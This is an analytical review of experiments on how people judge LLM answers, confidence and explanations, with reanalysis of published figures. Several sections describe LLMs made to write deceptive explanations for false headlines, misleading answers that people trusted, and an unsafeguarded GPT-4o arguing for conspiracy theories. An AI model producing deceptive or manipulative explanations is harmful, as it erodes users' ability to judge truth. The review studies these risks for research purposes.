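Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States, with a median age of 34, for their two main experiments. Each participant saw 40 LLM answers, each shown with its explanation under the question, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. About two-thirds of the participants saw answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in dozens of subjects from high-school physics to professional law. The rest saw short answers by GPT-4o-mini to trivia questions.

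The researchers measured the LLM's own confidence separately. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they showed the LLM its own answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability the LLM assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the LLMs' default explanations. In the second, another 179 people saw explanations with altered wording. The table includes the results for "matched" wording, in which explanations sounded more certain when the LLM's confidence was higher.

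| LLM and questions | ECE: LLM | ECE: people, default | ECE: people, matched | AUC: LLM | AUC: people, default | AUC: people, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, while the LLMs' probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. This discrimination gap was similar for all three LLMs.

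The calibration gap was less consistent. It was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, mainly because people were overconfident. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o-mini, although Steyvers and colleagues describe the LLM's error as much lower than people's in every case. On trivia, however, people's error involved more overconfidence than GPT-4o-mini's. People scored 0.084 on a separate measure that counts only overconfidence, while the model, which was somewhat underconfident, scored 0.008.

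Some of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted answers from across the range of the LLM's confidence, so they included more hard questions than a random sample would. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who believed the model was right about 85% of the time would have judged its general ability accurately and still counted as overconfident. The selection matters less for the multiple-choice questions, where GPT-3.5's accuracy was 63% on the full test and 55% on the selected questions, and PaLM2's was about the same on both.

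Participants were also not told how often the LLM was right, so the results can't show whether people would stay overconfident after learning the error rate, as Kahneman's assessors did.

People who saw multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers, and in 82% of cases they chose the LLM's. Although they had too much confidence in the LLM, this was sensible, because when they chose a different answer they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on even a mediocre LLM. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic weren't clearly better at spotting GPT-3.5's mistakes (AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others).

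### Longer explanations and more cautious wording

The second experiment varied the confidence the LLM was told to express ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the LLM. When there was no explanation, people saw only a statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

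Longer explanations, of about a hundred words, made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. It was 25 in favour of long explanations producing more confidence than short ones, and over 100 in favour of short explanations producing more than none. The average AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 was moderate evidence of no difference. Both AUCs were lower than in the first experiment, probably because the stated certainty was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

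This resembles the experiment with correlated aptitude tests, but it does not isolate the effect of coherence. Long explanations contain more technical terms and take more effort to read, and people may assume that a writer with more to say knows more.

The stated level of certainty strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest with "not sure" and highest with "sure". But the instructions sometimes changed the content of an explanation as well as its tone. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer was A, their velocity. When GPT-3.5 was instructed to explain A briefly and express uncertainty about it, it wrote that the correct answer was D. A reader might reasonably doubt A because of that contradiction, regardless of the tone.

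Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the LLM's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" when the LLM's probability for its answer was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that. They kept only the judgements where the participant happened to have seen the matching wording. Among these, people's AUC rose from about 0.59 to about 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM2. People's calibration also improved for all three.

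The estimate is probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.649 and its ECE was 0.203, which is still a little over half of the improvement. No one in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently matched the model's confidence, so it is unknown how much people would rely on the wording if they learned that it was informative. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the LLM rewrote its default explanation to sound more or less certain, produced similar gains.

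Matched wording gave people a rough measure of the LLM's own confidence, which they used, but it did not make them better judges of explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because people who know that an answer is doubtful still do not know which of the other three is right.

### Confidence in newer models

GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini are much weaker than current LLMs, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. The calibration results are more likely to have changed than the results on spotting errors, because greater accuracy reduces overconfidence but doesn't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to spot.

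*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 LLMs 200 questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Two models scored better than the human tester. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better.

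A leading model was extremely overconfident on a much harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it estimate its chance of resolving each of 100 research-level mathematical conjectures. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while an estimate of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. Its AUC was 0.714, however, so it usually gave higher estimates to the problems it went on to resolve than to those it didn't.

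Such a model would sound much too sure if its wording followed its stated confidence directly. A developer who knew the model's record could still use the estimates by raising the thresholds until "sure" applied only to problems the model usually solves. Matched wording helps only if the LLM's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the numbers can be far off. Stated confidence is also a different measure from the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used, so these figures don't update theirs.

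### Earlier studies of explanations

Researchers had doubts about explanations long before LLMs. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied "placebic" information, which has the form of a reason but no content. The standard example is a request to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies". People granted small requests of this kind about as readily as requests with a real reason. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) applies this concern to LLMs, arguing that users can trust meaningless explanations and that a bold explanation of an invented claim can give them false confidence in it.

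Other researchers studied explanations from AI systems that did one narrow task, such as classifying documents. Palod and colleagues report that *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether those were right or wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that explanations can increase reliance without bringing the hoped-for benefit of a person and an AI doing better together than either could alone.

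### Five ways of presenting an answer

Palod and colleagues tested whether this also holds for the kinds of explanation that LLM users see. They used difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the others at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

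The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering.
- The answer with a summary of the trace by another LLM. Several leading companies show their users summaries of this kind.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, which another LLM wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was right.
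- The answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

The LLM gave one-sided explanations because it was instructed to defend the answer, which was wrong half the time, not because it was deliberately trying to deceive.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements correct | r/w |
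|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 1.11 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 1.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 1.29 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 1.44 |

The last column divides the acceptance of right answers by the acceptance of wrong ones. It is an estimate of the ratio in Bayes' rule, with "people accept the answer" in place of "the answer sounds right". A ratio of 1.11 means that acceptance carries almost no information. Even the best condition only moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 1.44 to 1, or from a probability of 50% to 59%. (The paper's main text gives slightly different shares of correct judgements for some conditions. The shares in its appendix, which the table uses, are the ones that fit the acceptance rates.)

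In the three conditions where the text gave only support for the answer, people judged about as well as the readers of default explanations in the earlier study. Between 57% and 61% of their judgements were correct, equivalent to an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 in the earlier study. This agreement is reassuring because the two studies used different LLMs, questions and scales.

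### Whether explanations persuade without informing

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, while people who saw the answer alone accepted 60.4% and 54.2%. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The results do not support this for traces, because if traces only persuaded people, they should have raised acceptance of wrong answers too.

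The description fits one-sided explanations better, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Even here, the increase was larger for right answers (13.6 points) than for wrong ones (3.8 points).

False trust was highest for the answer alone and lower in all four other conditions, although the paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations increased it compared with no explanation. A footnote attributes the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the other groups should have known just as little, and the explanations probably lowered their false trust.

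People were least likely to accept wrong answers when given two-sided explanations. But with summaries too, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, contrary to the paper's claim that this was true only of two-sided explanations.

Two-sided explanations are not clearly better than traces. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with a trace would reject 25 right ones and accept 54 wrong ones, for 79 mistakes. People with a two-sided explanation would also make about 79 mistakes, rejecting about 32 right answers and accepting about 47 wrong ones. The choice depends on which mistake does more harm. For a drug dose, where accepting a wrong answer could be fatal and a second opinion is easy to get, the two-sided explanation is better.

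The comparison changes if the system is usually right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and people accept the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the experiment. They would make 279 mistakes with traces and about 338 with two-sided explanations, mostly by rejecting right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would make 100. People would probably accept more answers from a system they knew was this accurate, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how much the experiment's results depend on its AI being wrong half the time.

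Arguments on both sides may help because arguments against a right answer are often weak. DeepSeek R1 gave the right value for an integral in one problem, and the case against its answer consisted largely of slips that somebody might have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. When an answer is wrong, the LLM may be able to point to a real mistake. Readers could then compare the two arguments, even if they couldn't solve the problem. Comparison also mattered in *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), where people trusted LLM responses whatever kind of explanation came with them, but false explanations lowered their trust when they ranked several responses against each other. Palod and colleagues didn't test whether this is why arguments on both sides help, and an LLM that is wrong about a problem may also fail to find the real mistake.

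### How certain the differences are

Each condition had about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for acceptance of wrong answers is 44% to 64% with the answer alone and 37% to 57% with two-sided explanations. Two conditions seem to have had 24 people instead of 25, since 54.2% is 52 out of 96 judgements and can't be a whole number out of 100.

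The paper's main statistical tests compare every other condition with two-sided explanations. The only test it reports against the answer alone is the one with two-sided explanations, so it has no statistical support for the claim that traces or one-sided explanations increased false trust over having no explanation. Two of the twelve tests on people's judgements were significant at p < 0.05. People made fewer correct judgements with the answer alone than with two-sided explanations (p = 0.032), and they were more likely to accept a wrong answer with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). Traces and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly in how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.139).

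Even the two significant results, which come from regressions, are doubtful. When the paper compares the percentages directly, two-sided explanations have an advantage of 7.3 points over the answer alone, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The interval for one-sided explanations also includes zero. The regressions allowed for differences between participants and between problems, which usually widens such intervals, yet the regression intervals are narrower.

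People accepted right answers more often with a trace, by 14.6 points with an interval from about 2 to 28, according to a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent. The traces probably did help people recognise right answers, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found a small but statistically clearer effect of showing reasoning. People making decisions with advice from an AI agreed with it 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 90.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. In a second phase, they also had relevant information about personality fit that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI less often in that phase, but reasoning still raised agreement from 77.3% to 81.7%. Brief reasoning had about the same effect as extensive reasoning, unlike the effect of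 length that Steyvers and colleagues found. The second phase is worrying because people had a good reason to depart from the AI's advice and did so less often after reading its reasoning. However, higher agreement doesn't by itself show that people judged worse, since some of the advice they newly accepted may have been right.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before seeing the AI's answer to each problem, participants in Palod and colleagues' study reported whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. When they said they knew the answer, 80.0% of their judgements were correct with the AI's answer alone and 79.2% with a summary, but 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. More text may have given people reasons to doubt what they already knew.

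When people thought they might solve the problem, two-sided explanations did best, with 64.0% of judgements correct, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. The paper also recommends two-sided explanations for people who can't solve the problem, but in that group traces did slightly better, with more correct judgements (58.9% against 56.7%) and lower false trust (43.9% against 45.9%). One-sided explanations helped this group least, though it needed explanations most. Its false trust was 53.6% with them, almost the same as with the answer alone (54.3%).

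These comparisons are even less certain than the main ones. The paper doesn't report the number of judgements in each group or any statistical tests, and few people can have known the answers to such hard problems immediately. People also rated their own familiarity, and some who said they knew the answer were surely mistaken.

### Explanations that seem helpful

After judging each answer, all participants except those who saw only the answer reported whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. One-sided explanations had the highest share of positive responses, 83.0%, although a different LLM had written them after the answer was produced. Traces had the lowest share, 56.5%, although they were the only text DeepSeek R1 had produced while working towards its answer.

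People accepted 86.7% of the answers whose reasoning traces they found helpful and 35.6% of the others. Their judgements were correct 55.8% of the time in the first group and 66.7% in the second. This does not prove that a feeling of understanding caused them to accept wrong answers, because they rated each trace after judging the answer, and accepting an answer may have led them to rate its trace more favourably.

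The same figures can show whether an explanation that seems helpful is evidence of a right answer. For each kind of explanation, the paper separates those that seemed helpful from those that didn't, and reports how many answers people accepted, how many of those were wrong and how many judgements were correct. These figures imply that traces seemed helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. That would be weak evidence, and with so few judgements the difference may be due to chance. One-sided explanations seemed helpful for about 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, so finding one helpful barely changes the odds that the answer is right.

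## Deceptive explanations and belief in false news

In Palod and colleagues' study, the one-sided explanations defended answers to exam problems that most participants couldn't solve. People usually have some idea whether a news headline is true before an AI system gives its verdict, so an experimenter can measure how much an explanation changes their belief. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, with explanations for both right and wrong verdicts. Their data provide good evidence that deceptive explanations mislead people, but only partly support their claim that such explanations persuade people more than honest ones do.

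### The headline experiment

The researchers recruited 589 people in the United States, who each judged 20 headlines, for 11,780 judgements in total. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. The researchers randomly assigned 289 people to see only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and 300 to see a label with an explanation. The feedback was wrong about half the time, which the researchers disclosed only at the end.

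GPT-3, an early LLM, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline, the opening words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and 12 sample explanations drawn from the work of professional fact-checkers. It wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. The researchers ranked these by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated themselves, then checked the facts and logic of the best ones. This left 28 headlines, 17 true and 11 false, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Because of this selection, the explanations were probably more convincing than GPT-3's typical output.

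One false headline claimed that Anthony Fauci, a prominent American infectious-disease scientist, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Participants who saw explanations read one of these two (paraphrased here):

- **Honest:** This is false, because Barack Obama won the prize in 2009, not Fauci.
- **Deceptive:** This is true, because Fauci received the honour for his research on HIV and for encouraging international collaboration.

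The deceptive explanation resembles a real prize citation. The honest one is a bad argument for the right verdict, since Obama's prize in 2009 doesn't rule out a prize for Fauci in another year. GPT-3 generated both by completing a sentence, and the labels "honest" and "deceptive" refer only to whether an explanation supports the right verdict.

Honest and deceptive explanations each accompanied both true and false headlines. The experiment therefore can't show whether people find fake news more convincing than authentic news. Its main outcome was belief in the headlines, and the researchers measured trust in the AI separately with a questionnaire.

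### Belief after right and wrong feedback

The regression results imply these average ratings after feedback:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label with honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect on belief came from the wrong label. Compared with a correct label, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01 points. Adding a deceptive explanation to the wrong label raised belief in false headlines by another 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount.

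A quarter of a point is a modest difference on a scale from 1 to 5, but it changed which headlines people believed more. People who saw only a wrong label still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, whereas with deceptive explanations, they believed the false ones slightly more. The average rating of a false headline stayed below the midpoint of 3, so people became less sure that these headlines were false but did not, on average, come to believe them.

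Wrong labels lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.71. Danry and colleagues report larger effects for true headlines, writing that wrong labels lowered belief in them by 1.72 points and that explanations lowered it by a further 0.72. Both reported figures are interaction terms, which measure how much an effect on true headlines differs from the same effect on false ones. The first, −1.72, is the wrong label's effect on true headlines (−1.01) minus its effect on false ones (+0.71). Both also appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024).

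The reported increase of 0.32 for explanations of false headlines combines two effects. The gap in belief between wrong and right feedback was 0.71 points with labels alone and 1.03 with explanations. Of the increase, 0.25 came from deceptive explanations raising belief and 0.07 from honest explanations lowering it. For true headlines, explanations widened the gap by 0.40, of which 0.15 came from honest explanations raising belief. Explanations therefore strengthened the effect of both kinds of feedback, but strengthened that of wrong feedback more.

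The 2024 preprint also includes a parallel experiment in which 610 people judged trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black. Wrong labels had even larger effects, raising belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.38. Unlike in the other experiment, deceptive explanations added no significant effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about trivia because the stakes are lower. Alternatively, people who know nothing about a question may take the AI's word for it, so an explanation adds little.

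### Whether deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones

To compare persuasiveness, Danry and colleagues measured how far each person's rating moved after an explanation, ignoring the direction. Ratings of false headlines moved by 0.39 points on average after an honest explanation and 0.29 points more after a deceptive one. Ratings of true headlines moved by 0.54 points after an honest explanation and 0.40 points more after a deceptive one. The results table labels its columns "news headlines" and "trivia items", but the numbers of judgements fit false and true headlines. The paper's title claims that people change their beliefs "more often" after deceptive explanations, but this analysis measured the size of the changes, not how often they happened.

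The researchers had registered their main analysis before collecting the data, but not this comparison. A more serious problem is that ratings had more room to move in the deceptive direction. Someone who rates a false headline 2 can lower the rating by only 1 point after an honest explanation but can raise it by 3 after a deceptive one, and the analysis doesn't control for the starting rating.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how people rated the headlines before reading an explanation. After honest explanations, people rated false headlines 1.61 on average, and they had changed their ratings by an average of 0.39. Their starting average was therefore at most 2.00, and lower if some people raised their ratings. After deceptive explanations, the average rating was 2.64 and the average change was 0.68, so the starting average was 1.96 or higher. Headlines and explanations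 were randomly paired, so both groups of ratings should have started at about the same level, roughly 1.98. The same reasoning puts the starting average for true headlines at roughly 3.27, between 3.23 and 3.30. The table uses these estimates.

| Headline and explanation | Direction of push | Average move | Room to move | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, honest | Down | 0.37 | 0.98 | 38% |
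| False, deceptive | Up | 0.66 | 3.02 | 22% |
| True, honest | Up | 0.50 | 1.73 | 29% |
| True, deceptive | Down | 0.91 | 2.27 | 40% |

For false headlines, honest explanations produced a larger share of the possible change in belief than deceptive ones did, which reverses the paper's result. For true headlines, deceptive explanations still produced the larger share. But whether an explanation called a headline true or false seems to matter more than whether it was honest. Explanations that called a headline false produced about 40% of the possible change whether or not they were right, and explanations that called it true produced less.

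Another reasonable scale, besides share of room, treats the ratings as probabilities, with 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%. Bayes' rule then gives the factor by which each explanation changed the odds. For false headlines the factors were nearly equal, at about 2.1 for deceptive explanations and 1.8 for honest ones. For true headlines they were about 2.5 and 1.7. Deceptive explanations of true headlines therefore moved people more than honest ones on every scale, while the result for false headlines depends on the scale.

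An earlier experiment by the same team, described in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), produced a different pattern. In it, 128 people judged 14 headlines before and after reading an explanation, and the researchers scored their ratings for accuracy.

| Headlines | Accuracy before | After honest explanation | After deceptive explanation |
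|---|---|---|---|
| True | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

On true headlines, honest explanations moved people by 30.8 points and deceptive ones by 11.4. On false headlines, deceptive explanations moved people by 36.9 points and honest ones by 16.6. Averaged across both kinds of headline, each type of explanation moved people by about 24 points. This fits the title's claim of "just as convincing", although the paper never tests the two types directly against each other. People moved more easily towards "true" than towards "false" in this experiment, the opposite of the pattern in the later one.

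GPT-3 wrote the explanations in both experiments, and the researchers selected them in much the same way, so the conflicting patterns suggest that much depends on the particular headlines and explanations. With 14 headlines in one experiment and 28 in the other, a few unusually persuasive texts could change the result. Together, the experiments support the claim that people find deceptive explanations roughly as convincing as honest ones, which is a problem for readers who rely on explanations to catch errors.

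Some participants in the 2022 experiment were also told that the explanations came from a human fact-checker, and others that they came from an AI. The stated source made no significant difference to accuracy (56.1% and 57.6%) or trust. Automation bias, which depends on the advice coming from a machine, is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these explanations worked.

### Logical validity

The researchers also classified each explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right, and invalid otherwise. In the 2025 paper, people who received deceptive feedback on false headlines gave lower ratings when the explanation was invalid (an interaction of −0.35, p = 0.02). There was no significant difference for true headlines. One sentence in the 2024 preprint states that invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines, which contradicts the heading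 above it and the negative coefficient. The 2025 paper corrects this sentence.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. They also write that invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines had no effect, but their own regression doesn't support this. Invalid arguments still misled people, though less than valid ones did: the gap between deceptive and honest feedback was 0.92 points when the explanations were valid and 0.35 points smaller, or 0.57, when they were invalid.

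The evidence that logic made the difference is also thin. Only 11 headlines were false, and the researchers classified four of their deceptive explanations as valid and seven as invalid. The headlines with invalid explanations included one about Dick Cheney being hanged at Guantánamo Bay, and those with valid explanations included one about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook and delete it. People may have doubted the headlines with invalid explanations more because they were more far-fetched. The text describes an analysis of the 6,000 judgements made by people who saw explanations, but the results table lists 11,780 judgements, the total for all participants. If the table is right, about half the data came from people who never saw the explanations.

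Some of the classifications are doubtful too. One headline was that Putin had bombed a villa owned by Biden in Ukraine. The explanation classified as valid was that bombs had hit a road near a village where Biden had a villa, which would not prove that they had hit the villa. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the research, describes invalid explanations as "unrelated to the news title". The researchers may have measured an explanation's relevance to the headline more than whether the verdict followed from the explanation.

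A further analysis in the 2024 preprint is closer to the illusion of validity. GPT-4, a later LLM, split each deceptive explanation into separate claims and estimated how likely people were to think each claim was true, and how likely they were to think it supported the verdict. As the support score rose from 0 to 1, explanations misled people more, by 1.26 points for false headlines and 1.36 for true ones. The truth scores had no significant effect.

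This would be expected if people judge an explanation more by how well it fits the verdict than by whether its claims are true. But the estimated effects of the truth scores were not small (0.81 and 0.79 points), so the experiment may have had too few explanations to detect them. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the scores are an LLM's predictions of what people would think.

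Length had the opposite effect to the one Steyvers and colleagues found. Longer deceptive explanations were less successful at making people doubt true headlines, by about 0.03 points per extra word. Length made no clear difference for false headlines. A longer argument against a true headline may give readers more chances to notice a mistake. These explanations were usually only a sentence or two long, so the result can't be extended to the hundred-word explanations in the earlier study.

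### Reflection, trust and knowledge

Danry and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' scores on three questions from the cognitive reflection test and how they responded to wrong labels or deceptive explanations. In each question, a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and people have to resist it. Scores on this test do predict how well people recognise false news without AI help. Three questions measure reflection only roughly, so the study could have missed a moderate protective effect.

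People who reported more trust in AI were more influenced by its wrong labels. In the preprint's regression, a wrong label raised belief in false headlines, compared with a right label, by 0.81 points among people with average trust, 1.16 among those one standard deviation above average, and 0.46 among those one standard deviation below. Explanations neither strengthened nor weakened this relationship. But participants answered the trust questions after the headline task, and people who had accepted the AI's verdicts may have rated it more favourably as a result. The relationship therefore can't show that distrust protected anyone.

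The result for knowledge is easy to misread. Participants rated how much they knew about the topic of each headline. Danry and colleagues report that self-rated knowledge was associated with greater belief in false headlines after deceptive explanations, and the summary from MIT Media Lab calls this paradoxical. The coefficient behind the claim, 0.18, is another interaction term. Adding up all the relevant terms gives the actual difference in belief for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge:

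| Feedback on false headlines | Difference in belief |
|---|---|
| Right label | −0.11 |
| Right label with honest explanation | −0.18 |
| Wrong label | −0.16 |
| Wrong label with deceptive explanation | −0.05 |

People who considered themselves knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly less than other people did in every condition, though the difference nearly disappeared after deceptive explanations. They also believed true headlines more than other people did in every condition. These results are consistent with their having a little real knowledge, which a good-sounding argument can partly override.

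### Fact-checkers that are usually right

No one would knowingly deploy an AI fact-checker that is wrong half the time. The averages in the 2025 experiment suggest that a fact-checker would bring people's beliefs closer to the truth if it were right more than about 64% of the time, assuming people responded to feedback with explanations exactly as they did in the experiment. That figure is similar for true and false headlines. People might well rely more on a system they knew to be accurate, which would increase both its benefits and the harm from its remaining errors.

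Earlier studies of LLM fact-checking gave mixed results. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM explanations with search results as aids for checking claims. People were about equally accurate with either and faster with the explanations, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, as they seemed to in Palod and colleagues' study, but people still did no better than with search results.

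In *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested an LLM that correctly identified 90% of false headlines. Its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the LLM wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when the LLM was unsure about them. A fact-checker that is good at identifying false headlines can therefore still fail to help readers if it handles true ones badly. Both studies used older models, and a current LLM with access to search should make fewer of these errors.

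### Trust in wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied deliberately misleading explanations and measured trust instead of belief. They showed 205 people 40 test questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

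People gave the explanation as their reason in about 65% of cases, and the proportion was the same for right and wrong answers. In these cases, trust averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When people gave their own knowledge as the reason, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47. Explanations therefore barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while their own knowledge helped somewhat. People trusted wrong answers about a point more on hard questions than on easy ones, as expected if knowledge protects people mainly on questions they know something about.

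Fan and colleagues removed explanations that seemed untrustworthy before the study began, so the wrong answers came with better arguments than an unfiltered LLM would have given. The near-tie in trust between right and wrong answers also covers only the cases where people relied on the explanation. People were more likely to notice an error when they relied on something else, so the overall difference in trust was probably larger.

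The misleading explanations that people trusted most resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and evidence that looked authoritative. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. The illusion therefore seems to come more from how good the evidence looks than from liking the AI, although people can also be wrong about what made them trust something.

### Persuasion by newer models

LLMs have become much better at persuasion since GPT-3. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI with 56 elite debaters in text conversations about policy. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue most persuasively and had an average of about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points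 compared with a control group, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Policy attitudes are not simply right or wrong, so this result can't show whether the AI would have been as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the methods that made LLMs more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The LLMs persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, and people can check few of them during a conversation.

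### Conversations for and against conspiracy theories

The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. In earlier experiments, conversations with an LLM reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM could increase that belief just as easily. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an LLM to argue for or against it.

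This design largely avoids the problem of belief having more room to move in one direction than the other. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the average starting belief was 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the LLM, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory. The 1.5-point difference between the two effects was not significant (confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0). A second experiment, with the standard version of GPT-4o, also found no significant difference (11.9 points up and 12.9 down).

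An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth. On average this gave the LLM no clear advantage, but it was more likely to change beliefs by a very large amount when it argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points in that direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

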